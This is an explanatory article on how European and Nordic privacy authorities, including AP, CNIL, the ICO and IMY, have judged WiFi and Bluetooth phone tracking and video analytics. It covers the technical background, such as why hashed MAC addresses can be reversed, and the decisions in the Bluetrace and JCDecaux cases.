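# How European and Nordic privacy authorities treat video analytics and WiFi or Bluetooth tracking in public spaces

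## How phones and cameras track passers-by, and which law applies

Shops, city governments and transport operators across Europe count and sometimes track passers-by, most of whom do not know this is happening. Radio sensors pick up the WiFi and Bluetooth signals that phones send out, and software analyses camera footage of streets, platforms and shop floors. Operators use the results to plan staffing and shop layouts, measure queues and traffic, tell travellers which train has room and, in some places, alert guards.

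Data-protection authorities, the independent public bodies that enforce privacy law in each country, have judged phone and camera tracking systems since 2011. They include Datatilsynet in Norway, IMY in Sweden, AP in the Netherlands, CNIL in France and AEPD in Spain. Four questions recur in their decisions: whether the data are personal or anonymous, whether consent is necessary or possible, which other legal basis can apply, and whether an operator may reuse data for a new purpose. The answers often depend on technical details, such as how long a phone keeps the same address or whether the software compares faces.

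### What a passive sensor records

A phone that has not joined a WiFi network searches for one by regularly broadcasting short messages called probe requests. Access points (the radio stations of WiFi networks) reply if they are in range. The phone sends these messages automatically and without encryption, so any cheap receiver nearby can read them. Each message carries a MAC address, a 48-bit number that identifies the phone's WiFi chip. In a factory-assigned address, the first 24 bits identify the manufacturer and the last 24 identify the individual chip.

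A passive sensor is such a receiver. *Analysing the privacy policies of Wi-Fi trackers* (Demir, Cunche and Lauradoux, 2014) describes how the system records the time, the MAC address and the sensor's location in a database for every probe request. Eight of the fifteen tracking companies whose policies the paper examines also collected signal strength, which falls with distance.

An operator can work out a visitor's movements from these few items. Suppose a sensor at the north door of a shopping centre records an address at 12:04, a sensor outside a shoe shop records the same address from 12:09 to 12:31, and the north door records it again at 12:35. The operator now knows that one visitor stayed for about half an hour, spent most of it near the shoe shop and left by the same door. The time between first and last detection is the dwell time, and the sequence of sensors is the route. If three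 or more sensors detect the same device, software can compare the signal strengths and calculate a position. Studies cited in AEPD's *Wi-Fi Tracking Technologies* (2024), a guide that the Spanish authority wrote with its Catalan, Basque and Andalusian counterparts, report an accuracy of up to half a metre. If the operator keeps the records, it can also recognise a repeat visit when the same address appears on another day. Only five of the fifteen companies in the 2014 survey stated how long they kept data; the periods ran from 30 days to 30 months.

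Radio signals also pass through walls. An installer can point a camera away from a neighbour's window or mask part of the picture, but AEPD warns that a sensor in a shop may pick up phones in the flat upstairs and on the pavement outside. Switching WiFi off does not always stop a phone from sending these signals. In *Three Years Later*, Fenske, Brown and colleagues (2021) tested 160 phone models and found that a few, all running Android, kept sending probe requests with WiFi disabled.

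Bluetooth sensors work in much the same way. Phones, watches, headphones and cars send short announcements so that other devices can find them, and the sensors record each announcement and the address in it.

A beacon, by contrast, is a small transmitter that broadcasts its own fixed identifier over Bluetooth and records nothing about the phones around it. Tracking happens only if the phone has an app that recognises the beacon and has the owner's permission to use Bluetooth or location. The app can then show an offer or report to a server that the phone was next to a particular shelf. Unlike a passive sensor, the app can inform the owner and ask for consent on the phone's screen.

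### Changing addresses and how far they protect

Phone makers responded to this kind of tracking with MAC randomisation, in which the phone replaces its real address with random ones that change frequently. Apple introduced it for probe requests with iOS 8 in September 2014. Android followed with version 8.0, according to its *Implement MAC randomization* page.

Address randomisation took years to reach the phones people were using. Fenske and colleagues collected millions of probe requests in public places, mainly in the eastern United States. In 2016, 81.6% of the requests carried a hardware address, and in 2019 and 2020 the share was still 56.0%. They caution that the samples are not representative and include laptops and other equipment. Their laboratory tests are firmer evidence. They recorded what each phone sent from inside a shielded box, in some runs with a small robot tapping the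 screen to imitate use. All the Apple phones randomised their addresses, and nine of the ten Android 10 phones did so at all times, while many older Android phones used the real address always or occasionally. By 2024, AEPD put the share of devices without random addresses at 5 to 10%.

Randomisation protects a phone best when it has not joined a network. *State of Affairs for Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* (Zúñiga, Bernardos and Andersdotter, 2025) explains that a phone exposes its address while it scans for networks and in all its traffic once it has joined one. After joining, it usually keeps one address for that network. By default, an Android phone generates an address for each network and reuses it until the owner resets the phone to factory settings, according to Android's *MAC randomization behavior*. Since iOS 18, Apple's phones also keep a fixed address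 by default on well-secured networks, but change it periodically on open networks and on those with a login page. A regular customer who once typed in a café's WiFi password may therefore remain recognisable there for years, though under an address that other networks never receive. A smaller gap, described in Apple's *Privacy features when connecting to wireless networks*, is that the phone does not randomise its address in scans when it is trying to connect to a preferred network.

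Because phones change their addresses, a system that counts each new address as a new visitor may count one person waiting for a bus as ten. Suppliers therefore have a reason to link the signals in other ways, usually by fingerprinting. Besides the address, a probe request contains technical fields, such as a list of the WiFi chip's capabilities. Software combines these fields with the timing and strength of the signals to group messages that probably came from the same phone.

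Sources differ on how well this works. AEPD concludes that current techniques can single out devices in a high percentage of cases. *Persistent Device Identity for Network Access Control* (2026) reports that *Bleach*, a system from 2024, reached up to 99% accuracy. It adds that accuracy falls when more devices are in range, and that the fingerprints change with each update of the phone's software.

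In *Can Machine Learning Break Wi-Fi Privacy?*, Puig, Michaelides and colleagues (2026) used a clustering program to sort recorded probe requests from 22 phones by device, without using the addresses to link them. The program assigned 89.6% of the requests to the right phone, but Puig and colleagues call this figure potentially misleading. A third of the requests came from a single Samsung Galaxy S4, an old model that transmits a great deal, and the program sorted all of these correctly. The average success rate per phone was 66.5%, and for five phones, including both Google Pixel 3a phones, the program got no requests right. The phones also stood still within five metres of the simulated sensors, and none was newer than the iPhone 12.

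Phone makers have since closed some of the gaps. Probe requests carry a sequence number, which used to show that two addresses belonged to the same phone. Since iOS 16.1, Apple has reset this number with each new address. The evidence suggests that a sensor can still link some signals from a recent phone over a short time. Recognising that phone a week later, in a crowd with hundreds of the same model, is much harder, and the experiment with 22 phones did not demonstrate it. Old phones and phones that join the network remain easy to follow.

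### Why hashing an address does not hide it

Many operators run the MAC address through a hash function, which turns any input into a code of fixed length, and store the code instead of the address. Nobody can run the calculation backwards. Because the same address always gives the same code, operators can measure dwell times, routes and repeat visits just as well with the code as with the address.

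It also makes the code easy to undo, because there are so few possible addresses. An attacker, or the operator, can hash every one of them and see which result matches a stored code. A 48-bit address has 2^48 possible values, or about 2.8 × 10^14. A machine that tests 10 billion codes a second needs

2.8 × 10^14 ÷ 10^10 ≈ 28,000 seconds,

which is a little under 8 hours. One run is enough for the whole database, since the machine can compare each result with all the stored codes at once.

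Ten billion codes a second is a cautious figure. In a speed test posted on the forum of hashcat, a password-recovery program, one consumer graphics card calculated 26.8 billion codes a second with the common function SHA-256. At that speed, the search takes about three hours. The real search is much smaller, because manufacturers have received only a fraction of the possible addresses. The allocated addresses fit into 39 bits, according to *Practical Hash-based Anonymity for MAC Addresses*, and a search that starts with the most common manufacturers finds half of the addresses within 31 bits. At 10 billion codes a second, a 39-bit search takes 55 seconds and a 31-bit search takes a fifth of a second.

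Researchers carried out such attacks more than a decade ago. Demir and colleagues used a graphics card of the time to attack 1,000 hashed addresses, searching the manufacturer prefixes that covered 99% of their sample. This took 11 seconds with one widely used hash function and 160 seconds with a slower one. The computer scientist Jonathan Mayer needed 12 minutes and 65 cents' worth of computing, according to a post of his quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Retail Tracking and Privacy Crypto Cracked in Minutes*. In Web Policy's *Questionable Crypto in Retail Analytics* (2014), he concluded that data tied to a particular device always lead back to an individual.

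A secret key helps against outsiders. The operator mixes a long random number into every calculation, so a thief who has only the codes must also guess the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many for any computer to try. But the operator holds the key and can repeat the 8-hour search at any time. So can an employee or intruder who obtains both the codes and the key, which was Mayer's objection. The key also doesn't prevent tracking, because each phone still has one constant code.

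Changing the salt daily, the random value that the operator adds to a phone's address before hashing, gives more protection. If the operator replaces the salt every midnight, a phone gets one code on Monday and an unrelated one on Tuesday. The data still show routes and dwell times within a day, but not repeat visits on different days. This works only if the operator deletes the old salts. If it keeps them, it can hash each possible address with both Monday's and Tuesday's salts and link the two days again. Until midnight, anyone who has the current salt can still find the address behind a code by hashing possible addresses until one matches.

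Randomisation makes reversing a code somewhat less useful to an attacker, who recovers only an invented address that the phone may already have stopped using. But someone can still follow the code through a city centre for an afternoon without reversing it. The central dispute in the Dutch Enschede case is whether such a code identifies a person.

### From image to alert: video analytics

Ordinary surveillance cameras produce images for people to watch, while video analytics uses software to interpret them. The French authority, CNIL, calls cameras with such software "augmented". Its *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) applies the term to software that automatically analyses images, for example to detect shapes or objects or to analyse movements. The software may run on new cameras or on an existing network.

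The first step is detection, in which a program trained on many labelled pictures examines each frame and draws a box around whatever it classifies as a person, a bicycle or a bag. To count them, the program adds up the boxes in an area, or adds one whenever a box crosses a line that the operator has drawn across the picture. If the camera does this itself and deletes each image immediately, only the count leaves the device.

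The software must follow a person to measure how long they wait or which way they walk. It compares the boxes around people in successive frames by position, speed and appearance, and gives matching boxes the same temporary number. Following someone from one camera to the next is harder because the person is out of view in between. The software then describes the person's clothing, build and colours as a list of numbers and searches for a similar list in the other camera's images. This list can be used to recognise the same person again, much as a MAC address is used to recognise the same phone, but it normally works only until the person changes clothes.

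Other programs estimate traits such as age group or sex from a person's face or body, for instance to describe a shop's customers or choose what an advertising screen shows. These estimates can be wrong. Still other programs flag events, such as an unattended bag, a person lying on the ground, someone walking against the permitted direction, or a crowd growing too dense. Some events can be detected with a simple rule about boxes and lines, while others need a program trained on examples. An alert normally goes to an operator, who looks at the screen and decides what to do.

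Face recognition is a separate step that establishes who somebody is. The software finds a face, converts its features into a template, which is another list of numbers, and compares this with stored templates of known people. This is called remote biometric identification when it happens at a distance and without the person's participation. A program that guesses a passer-by's age from the face does not identify anyone, and CNIL treats the two under different legal regimes. But an operator may be able to add recognition to existing cameras with new software.

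### Personal data and the organisations that answer for them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and is also in force in Norway and Iceland. It replaced a 1995 directive that used largely the same basic concepts. The authorities decided the earliest cases under that directive. National authorities agree on common guidelines in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB); before 2018 they did so in the Article 29 Working Party.

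The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, even without a name. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the operator or anybody else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. These expressly include singling out, which is isolating one person's records in a dataset. Cost, time and available technology help determine which means are reasonably likely. AEPD gives the example of a phone that visited one shop twice and another three times and spent 16 nights in a particular hotel. The record contains no name, but someone with very little extra information could work it out.

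Pseudonymised data identify a person only by a code, which can be linked back to them using additional information held separately. They remain personal data for whoever can make that link. Data are anonymous, and fall outside the GDPR, if nobody can identify a person from them by means reasonably likely to be used. A table of hourly visitor numbers is normally anonymous, but the data used to produce it usually are not. AEPD points out that anonymisation is itself an operation on personal data, so the GDPR applies at least from collection until anonymisation is complete. CNIL considers that augmented cameras also generally capture and analyse personal data, even if the operator only wants a count.

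The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it is responsible for compliance. A company that handles data for the controller and on its instructions is a processor. A city that orders pedestrian counts is typically a controller, and its sensor supplier is a processor. If the supplier uses the data for its own purposes, for example by combining data about visitors to all its client shops into profiles, it becomes a controller itself and needs its own justification. An authority can order a controller to stop, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

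### Legal bases and limits on use

Every processing of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR:

- consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous;
- necessity for a contract with the person concerned;
- necessity for complying with a legal obligation;
- necessity for protecting someone's vital interests, in practice life or physical safety;
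- necessity for a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority, with a foundation in law;
- necessity for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh them.

Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their official tasks. Five of the six legal bases require necessity, so a controller cannot rely on them if a less intrusive method, such as a light barrier at the door, would achieve its goal just as well. Authorities have disagreed about which basis can justify phone tracking.

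A legal basis covers a particular purpose. Purpose limitation requires a controller to state its purposes when it collects data and not to use the data later in a way that is incompatible with them. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection and the consequences for the people concerned. The GDPR treats statistics as a compatible purpose if the controller applies suitable safeguards. However, if a shop has analysed customers' movements in order to arrange its shelves, AEPD considers it hard to justify sending those customers offers for the products on those shelves.

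Data minimisation means that the controller may process only the amount and detail of personal data that its purpose requires. A shop that wants to know its busiest hour, for example, does not need the routes of individual visitors. Under a related rule, the controller must delete or anonymise the data once they are no longer needed for that purpose.

Article 9 gives some data stronger protection. It prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless one of its listed exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The controller needs that exception in addition to a basis under Article 6. Biometric data result from specific technical processing of bodily or behavioural features, such as the template used in face recognition. An ordinary photograph or video is not biometric data merely because it shows a face. Article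 9 also protects data that reveal health, religion or political opinions. Location data can reveal such information, for example when a sensor registers the same phone every week at a cancer clinic or a mosque.

### Duties before and during operation

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The GDPR lists large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible places as one such case. The controller must describe the system, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to address them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before processing begins.

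The operator must also tell people who it is, why it wants their data, what its legal basis is, how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. It must do this no later than when it collects the data. For equipment in a public space, this usually means a sign with the essentials and a fuller text elsewhere. For video analytics, CNIL requires operators to explain that the cameras are augmented and what the software does, because passers-by cannot tell by looking. A sign that shows only a camera does not meet this requirement.

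Where the legal basis is a public task or legitimate interests, people have a right to object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons that override their interests. This right is hard to apply to either technology. CNIL observes that cameras film everyone in view and cannot skip people who have objected, so in most cases lawful use depends on a legal rule that sets the right aside. Tracking companies once let people opt out by adding their MAC address to a list, although four of the fifteen companies in the 2014 survey did not mention this in their policies. This kind of opt-out does not work for phones that keep changing their address.

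### The police and the rule on devices

A separate 2016 directive, not the GDPR, applies when the police and other competent authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Each country has put it into national law. Which rules apply depends on the purpose of the processing and the body responsible, so the same cameras can come under the GDPR when a city counts pedestrians and under the police rules when officers search the images for a suspect. A shop that looks for thieves on its own behalf stays under the GDPR. The EU's AI Act has since added rules about the systems themselves, including limits on remote biometric identification.

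Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's 2002 law on privacy in electronic communications, gives phones further protection. Anyone who wants to store information on a user's device, or access information already stored there, needs the user's consent. The exceptions are access for the sole purpose of transmitting a communication and access that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. The article applies even if the information is not personal data, and a controller cannot rely on legitimate interests or another GDPR basis instead of consent. Cookies are the familiar example, but the rule also covers an app that stores or reads identifiers on the phone when it detects a beacon. It is less clear whether the rule covers a passive sensor, because the phone broadcasts its address unprompted and the sensor only receives it.

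## The first European decisions on phone tracking, 2011 to 2018

The earliest decisions on phone tracking rested on general data protection law rather than the ePrivacy Directive. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 13/2011 on Geolocation services on smart mobile devices* (2011), the national authorities considered that the ePrivacy Directive covered only location data that telecom operators processed from their base stations. Everyone else who located phones came under the 1995 Data Protection Directive if the data were personal. The main dispute of the next few years was whether the data were personal.

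### An address and a place

The Working Party adopted the opinion on 16 May 2011, when companies were mapping WiFi access points so that a phone could calculate its position from nearby networks. Shops were not its main concern, and it left aside the details of Bluetooth and similar technologies in shopping centres and airports, but it added that many of its conclusions on legal basis, information and people's rights applied there too.

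Its argument began with the fact that people carry their phones all day, put them on the bedside table at night and seldom lend them to anyone. Positions recorded with a phone's MAC address can point to a home or a workplace, and repeated observations can reveal who owns the phone. Even if the owner's name remains unknown, the address allows someone to single out the phone's user.

Home routers were a harder case, because their owners are not always easy to identify. In the countryside, a router's position may point to a single house, whose owner can be found in a property register or phone book. In a dense block of flats, it points to several households, and finding the right one could take unreasonable effort. The Working Party concluded that companies should treat all router addresses with a calculated location as personal data, because a company is unlikely to know which owners it could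 identify. The same reasoning applies to a shop's sensor, which cannot distinguish a tourist's phone from that of a neighbour who walks past every morning.

For online services that locate phones, the Working Party considered prior, informed consent the main legal basis. Neither silence nor a chance to opt out counted as consent. The Working Party also warned of "function creep", in which companies find new purposes for location data they already hold. Companies could keep such data for at most 24 hours, according to Inside Privacy's *Article 29 Working Party releases Opinion on geo-location data* (2011). Passive sensors cannot display a consent request as an app can, so the authorities that later judged them had to decide what could replace consent.

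### Three tests for anonymous data

On 10 April 2014, the Working Party explained in Opinion 5/2014 how to judge whether an operator has made its data anonymous. Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party’s Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* lists three risks that the operator must address: singling out, linkability and inference.

Suppose that a building contains shops and a clinic, and that the sensor operator has replaced each MAC address with a code. Its records, invented here, might look like this:

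| Row | Code | Day | Time | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A7 | Monday | 08:55 | Staff door |
| 2 | A7 | Monday | 17:05 | Staff door |
| 3 | A7 | Tuesday | 08:57 | Staff door |
| 4 | C2 | Tuesday | 10:02 | North door |
| 5 | C2 | Tuesday | 10:06 | Clinic |
| 6 | F9 | Tuesday | 10:03 | North door |
| 7 | F9 | Tuesday | 10:07 | Clinic |

Anyone can single out a person by selecting the rows with code A7. The rows contain no name, but a colleague who sees who comes in by the staff door at 08:55 can tell whose they are.

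Linkability is the ability to connect records about the same person, within one database or across several. The code A7 connects a phone's arrival on Monday with its arrival on Tuesday. If the car park next door uses the same hash function and key, A7 will also appear in its records, perhaps beside a number plate.

Inference means deducing something about a person from other values in the data. Both phones that passed the north door just after ten on Tuesday reached the clinic four minutes later. A man who saw his neighbour enter by that door then can conclude that she went to the clinic, without knowing whether her phone is C2 or F9.

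Operators can reduce these risks by randomising the data, such as by shifting each time by a few random minutes, or by generalising it, such as by giving only the hour. Shifting the times would do little to protect A7, whose rows would still share a code. A table from the opinion, reproduced in WSGR Data Advisor's *Personal Data, Anonymization, and Pseudonymization in the EU* (2015), lists singling out as a remaining risk when an operator only adds noise. Replacing the rows with counts works better unless the counts are tiny. Counts of two phones at the north door and two at the clinic would almost reveal the neighbour's visit, but counts of 214 and nine would not.

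The Working Party classed hashing as pseudonymisation, not anonymisation. In *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014*, El Emam and Álvarez (2015) found that the opinion usefully clarified some topics but made little progress on others, and asked whether operators could put its recommendations into practice. Sensor companies had a similar concern, because they measure how long a visitor stays using the same hashed code that fails the first two tests.

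### Bluetrace: shoppers, passers-by and neighbours

DutchNews' *Shops are secretly monitoring consumers via their mobile phones* (2014) reported that at least three retail chains in the Netherlands were secretly tracking their customers' phones, and that one group had just introduced the technology in all 160 of its shops. The Dutch authority AP, which was called CBP until 2016, opened an investigation on its own initiative into Bluetrace, a company that supplied such systems. Bosch and van Eijk (2016), in *Wifi-tracking in de winkel(straat)*, call it the leading case because AP had never before tested WiFi tracking against the Dutch data protection act.

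Bluetrace's sensors recorded each device's MAC address, the signal strength, the date and time, and the sensor's serial number. The company used these data to calculate how many different devices were in range, how they moved, which entered the shop and which only passed it, and what share had been there before. The sensors ran day and night. Bluetrace told the public nothing about them, either in the shops or on its website. It had set no retention period for the data, although it replaced the measurements with hashed values after three weeks at most.

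AP published its findings on 1 December 2015, after more than a year's work. It concluded that a device's MAC address and location together could identify its owner. It pointed out that Bluetrace had given measurements to criminal investigators and that courts had used data of this kind as evidence. Hashing did not change AP's conclusion, because Bluetrace held the algorithms it had used to produce the codes. AP also found that the shops were not solely responsible. Bluetrace decided which data to process, for how long and by what means, so it was at least a joint controller.

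Unlike the Working Party in its 2011 opinion, AP did not insist on consent as the legal basis. It accepted that measuring visitor numbers, crowding and routes through a shop could be a legitimate interest, but found that Bluetrace's way of doing it went further than necessary. AP wanted the company to limit its measurements in time and space, delete or fully anonymise the data within 24 hours, and inform people. It suggested stickers, signs and brochures in the shops, signs on the paths leading to shopping centres, and public notices outside. It also wanted people living nearby to receive information addressed to them and an effective way to opt out.

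Bluetrace responded that it now stored the data anonymously and erased them after 48 hours (DutchNews, *Tracking shop customers using wifi signals breaks privacy rules*, 2015). By the following year it had cut the period to 24 hours, restricted measurements to opening hours and to one metre outside the shops, and explained on its website how to opt out. In June 2016, AP wrote to the national associations of retailers and municipalities to set out the requirements and warn that it might enforce them.

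These changes satisfied AP only for people inside the shops. In an order published on 1 September 2016, it accepted that Bluetrace's business interest now outweighed shop visitors' interest in not being recorded. It found that the company did not need to store traceable data on passers-by, because it could simply count them. The sensor had to anonymise or delete their data immediately. AP also found that Bluetrace had no legitimate interest in the movements of residents, who must be able to feel undisturbed in their homes. It gave the company six months to comply. If Bluetrace missed that deadline, it would owe 5,000 euros a week, up to 100,000 euros.

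A sensor probably cannot follow these distinctions exactly, because a probe request does not reveal whether its sender is shopping, walking past or at home upstairs. Signal strength helps, but Bluetrace analysed how devices moved to distinguish visitors from passers-by, and that requires keeping the data for at least a short time. The order therefore favoured short range and quick deletion over sorting people afterwards.

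### JCDecaux and the pedestrians of La Défense

On 4 February 2015, while AP was investigating Bluetrace, the advertising company JCDecaux asked CNIL for permission to run a four-week test at La Défense, the business district west of Paris. French environmental law required CNIL's authorisation for any automatic measurement of an advertisement's audience, so CNIL could assess the system before JCDecaux used it.

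JCDecaux planned to install six WiFi boxes in its advertising panels on the pedestrian plaza. The boxes would detect phones within 25 metres and calculate their positions, which the company would use to estimate the number of pedestrians and their routes. To make the data anonymous, it intended to cut the last half-byte from each MAC address, add a salt and hash the result with a secret key.

Cutting off a half-byte removes 4 of the address's 48 bits, so that each shortened address could belong to any of 2^4 = 16 devices. That sounds like a small crowd to hide in, but the other fifteen devices are probably somewhere else. Suppose that 10,000 phones cross the plaza, that they all have the same manufacturer prefix, and that their individual numbers are evenly spread. The individual part of the address shrinks from 24 bits to 20, which leaves 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible values. The chance that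 a particular phone shares its shortened address with another phone on the plaza is then about

9,999 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.95%.

More than 99% of the phones would still have a code to themselves, and phones from several manufacturers would collide even less often.

CNIL refused JCDecaux permission on 16 July 2015. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, CNIL considered the technique to be pseudonymisation. JCDecaux had assumed that its data would be anonymous, so it had made no arrangements for people to object, see their data or have them corrected. CNIL also found that the company would give pedestrians too little information.

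JCDecaux challenged the refusal before the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court. It argued that the risk of identifying anyone was negligible because the test was short and the company wanted only to raise the value of its panels, for which the identity of passers-by was irrelevant. The court dismissed the case on 8 February 2017 (Council of State, 2017). It held that data are anonymous only when neither the controller nor a third party can identify the person, directly or indirectly, and that they are not anonymous if it is still possible to isolate an individual or to link two records about the same individual.

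The judges found that JCDecaux's plan failed this test for two reasons. First, salting and hashing may keep outsiders away from the data, but the controller can still identify people, link their records and draw conclusions about them. Second, JCDecaux wanted to measure how often the same phone came back and how it moved between panels over the four weeks. The court therefore upheld CNIL's finding that the company's objectives were incompatible with anonymisation. A longer key or a better hash function would not have helped, because the company needed each phone's code to stay the same.

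JCDecaux had also complained that CNIL ignored the distinctions in Opinion 5/2014. The court replied that the Working Party's recommendations were not binding. The court's own test still closely resembles the three risks in that opinion, so Dutch and French authorities separately reached much the same view of hashing.

The French standard was stricter than the 1995 directive's. The directive referred to the means "likely reasonably to be used" to identify someone, whereas the French act that the court applied referred to all the means available to the controller or anyone else. Under the directive's wording, a company might have found it easier to argue that the risk of identification was too remote. JCDecaux would probably still have lost, because it would have held the key itself. The question is harder when an operator cuts off more of the address and destroys what it does not need, which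 is roughly what the parties later argued about in Enschede.

The court also rejected JCDecaux's argument about what information its signs had to give pedestrians. French law required less information when a company anonymised data shortly after collecting them, but JCDecaux could not use this exception because its data would not be anonymous. It also could not claim that it collected the data only indirectly. The court regarded the collection as direct even though pedestrians did not have to do anything for the boxes to read their phones, so JCDecaux had to inform them.

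### Signs, privacy zones and human decisions

Much of the international discussion also concerned information and opt-outs. The International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications (the Berlin Group) brings together privacy regulators and academics from around the world. At its meeting in Berlin on 13 and 14 October 2015, it dealt with two papers, one on location tracking through mobile devices and one on intelligent video analytics. Both appeared in January 2016. Meyer (2016) pointed out in *Here’s How To Make In-Store Tracking Less Creepy* that the recommendations are not binding and represent a middle ground between many legal systems.

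In the location paper, the group asked for physical and digital signs that state the purpose of the tracking and name the organisation responsible. It also wanted industry to develop a standard symbol for tracking, like the one for cameras, according to Out-Law News' *Retailers urged to create 'CCTV-like' symbol to inform customers of mobile tracking*. Operators should create "privacy zones" without tracking in places such as toilets, first-aid rooms and prayer rooms. They should not collect data outside their premises, and could avoid doing so by placing receivers carefully, taking samples and measuring only at certain times. The group also recommended gaps between the areas that sensors cover, so that operators could not reconstruct an unbroken route. Staff needed particular attention because a system could follow them for a whole working day, much longer than it would follow a customer.

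Accounts of the paper differ on consent. Meyer reports that the group wants businesses to ask for consent before collecting any information. In the passages that Out-Law News describes, the group calls for consent at two later points, when a shop combines location data with other data about the customer and when it shares individually identifiable data with others. If a shop added beacon tracking to its loyalty card app, for example, the group doubted that customers who merely accepted the update would be fully informed.

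The group's main additional concern about video analytics was how operators use the software's conclusions. It opposed automated decisions about individuals based on an evaluation of their behaviour, especially where profiles include race or health, and required at least human intervention. Under this rule, software could flag someone who seemed to be loitering, but a guard would have to decide whether to approach them. Simon Rice, technology manager at the UK regulator, took part in the group's work. In *How shops can use your phone to track your every move* (Rice, 2016), he gave milder examples, including advertising screens that estimate a viewer's age and sex, and recorded messages that reprimand people for parking illegally. He considered the privacy consequences significant even when nobody intends to identify anyone.

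At the time, there was little to test the video paper against, as European rules for analytical cameras came several years later. Phone tracking had already led to a Dutch investigation and a French refusal, and the Norwegian and Swedish authorities were beginning to assess it too.

### The more permissive British guidance

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance on WiFi location analytics on 16 February 2016. The UK was then an EU member and applied the 1995 data protection directive through its Data Protection Act. The ICO said a MAC address could identify an individual even if the operator did not know the person's name. According to Osborne Clarke's (2016) summary, the ICO recommended that operators assess the privacy risks, define a clear purpose, put up signs at the entrance and reminders inside, and limit where and how long they collect data.

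The ICO left more to operators than AP did. AP set a limit of 24 hours, while the ICO asked operators to keep personal data no longer than their purpose required. The ICO accepted either an opt-in or an opt-out. Boardman describes the proposed methods in *ICO publishes new guidance on Wi-Fi location analytics*. A device at the entrance could read the phone's MAC address and offer its owner a choice, or visitors could enter the address on a web page. The second method required visitors to know their MAC address, which few people do.

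The ICO was also more optimistic about anonymisation. It suggested that a shop measuring footfall or a station operator measuring traffic flow could anonymise the MAC address, since neither needed to identify anyone. This is plausible for footfall but more doubtful for traffic flow, because an operator that wants to know how many people walk from platform 2 to the east exit must recognise the same phone at both places. It could use a code for each phone, delete the codes a few minutes later and keep only the totals. If it stored the codes for a month, it would have much the same data as JCDecaux. The summaries of the guidance do not make this distinction, although Rice had written that operators should transform the address so that it no longer relates to the device.

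In *Location data*, the ICO also took the view that location data from a business's own WiFi equipment generally fell outside the strict ePrivacy rules on such data. The Data Protection Act still applied, but it allowed an operator to choose a legal basis other than consent.

Critics doubted whether opt-outs gave people a real choice. *Wifi location data* (2016), from Jisc, the British education network organisation, noted that signs were probably the only way to inform people whose phones had not joined the network. Anyone who objected had to avoid the area or turn off the device, and some visitors, such as a student with a lecture in the building, could do neither. The ICO's later guidance under the GDPR was clearer about identifiers. It listed MAC addresses among the online identifiers that can be personal data and said that pseudonymisation does not change their status, according to Fox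 Rothschild's *What Qualifies as Personal Data Under GDPR* (2019).

### An interest in crowds

Tracking companies consistently replied that they sold statistics about crowds and had no interest in who the people were. A code of conduct for the American industry made this argument more precise. It called data "de-personalized" if a company could link them to a particular device but not reasonably to a particular consumer. Hashing a MAC address was one way to achieve this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *MAC Addresses and De-Identification* acknowledges that even under the code, such data were not fully "de-identified", because most companies linked the hashed addresses to individual devices.

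Advertisers in France also complained of unequal treatment. In an article by Dauvergne (2017), someone from the industry objected that web companies and phone operators also earned money from advertising but escaped the rules for street panels. The complaint had some basis in JCDecaux's case, because the duty to obtain CNIL's prior authorisation applied specifically to advertising devices. But it supported supervising the competitors too, and was irrelevant to whether a hashed address identifies a phone.

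The Working Party wrote in 2011 that location data could be personal if the controller or someone else could identify people from it, even if that was not the purpose. The European authorities did not accuse the companies of wanting to know names. Bluetrace, for example, had set out to count shoppers, but its measurements ended up with criminal investigators.

AP reasoned that a firm interested only in the size of the crowd on the pavement, as the companies said they were, can count it and discard the addresses at once. Discarding them has little effect on a product that only provides a count, but a much greater effect on one that includes the share of returning customers, because the sensor must keep a record of each phone until it comes back. Demand for such figures continued after the JCDecaux ruling. In October 2018, five months after the GDPR began to apply, CNIL observed that more and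 more companies were using devices to count visitors, model their routes and calculate how often they returned, according to Mondaq's *CNIL Details Rules on Audience and Traffic Measuring in Publicly Accessible Areas* (2018).

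## Early assessments in Norway and Sweden, 2015 to 2018

In October 2015, the Swedish authority IMY, called Datainspektionen until 2021, accepted a system that counted phones in the centre of Västerås, a city west of Stockholm. By then the system deleted each phone's data within seconds. IMY still considered this to be processing of personal data, so the operator needed a legal basis and had to inform passers-by. In 2016, its Norwegian counterpart, Datatilsynet, studied phone sensors, beacons and video analytics in a single project. It wanted consent for beacons, but applied the existing rules on surveillance cameras to video analytics.

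### Hashed number plates in Täby

IMY had assessed hashed identifiers once before, in a case about a car park. Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt personuppgiftslagen (1998:204)* (2012) concerns Facility Labs, a company whose system showed advertisements to drivers arriving at a shopping centre in Täby, north of Stockholm. The company ran the same system at six other places.

Facility Labs bought a list of cars and their owners from the Swedish Transport Agency. It hashed each registration number with a fixed salt, sorted the cars into six classes from budget to luxury, and added statistics on age, income and housing in the owner's postcode area. A sensor at the entrance read the plate of each arriving car, hashed it the same way and looked up the hash. A screen about 50 metres further on then showed an advertisement chosen for that class of car. The company also stored the visits, so it could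 tell its customers how often people from an area came back.

IMY found that the codes were personal data, because anyone who knew the function could hash every possible plate and compare the results. This is quick because three letters and three digits allow at most 26^3 × 10^3 ≈ 17.6 million combinations, far fewer than there are MAC addresses.

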